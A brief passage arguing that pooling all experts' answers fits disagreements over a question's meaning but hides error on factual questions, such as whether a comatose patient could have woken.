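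Accepting all of the experts' answers works only when they disagree about what the question means. When specialists disagree about whether a patient in a coma could have woken, the question has one right answer, and accepting all of their estimates would hide that some of them are wrong.
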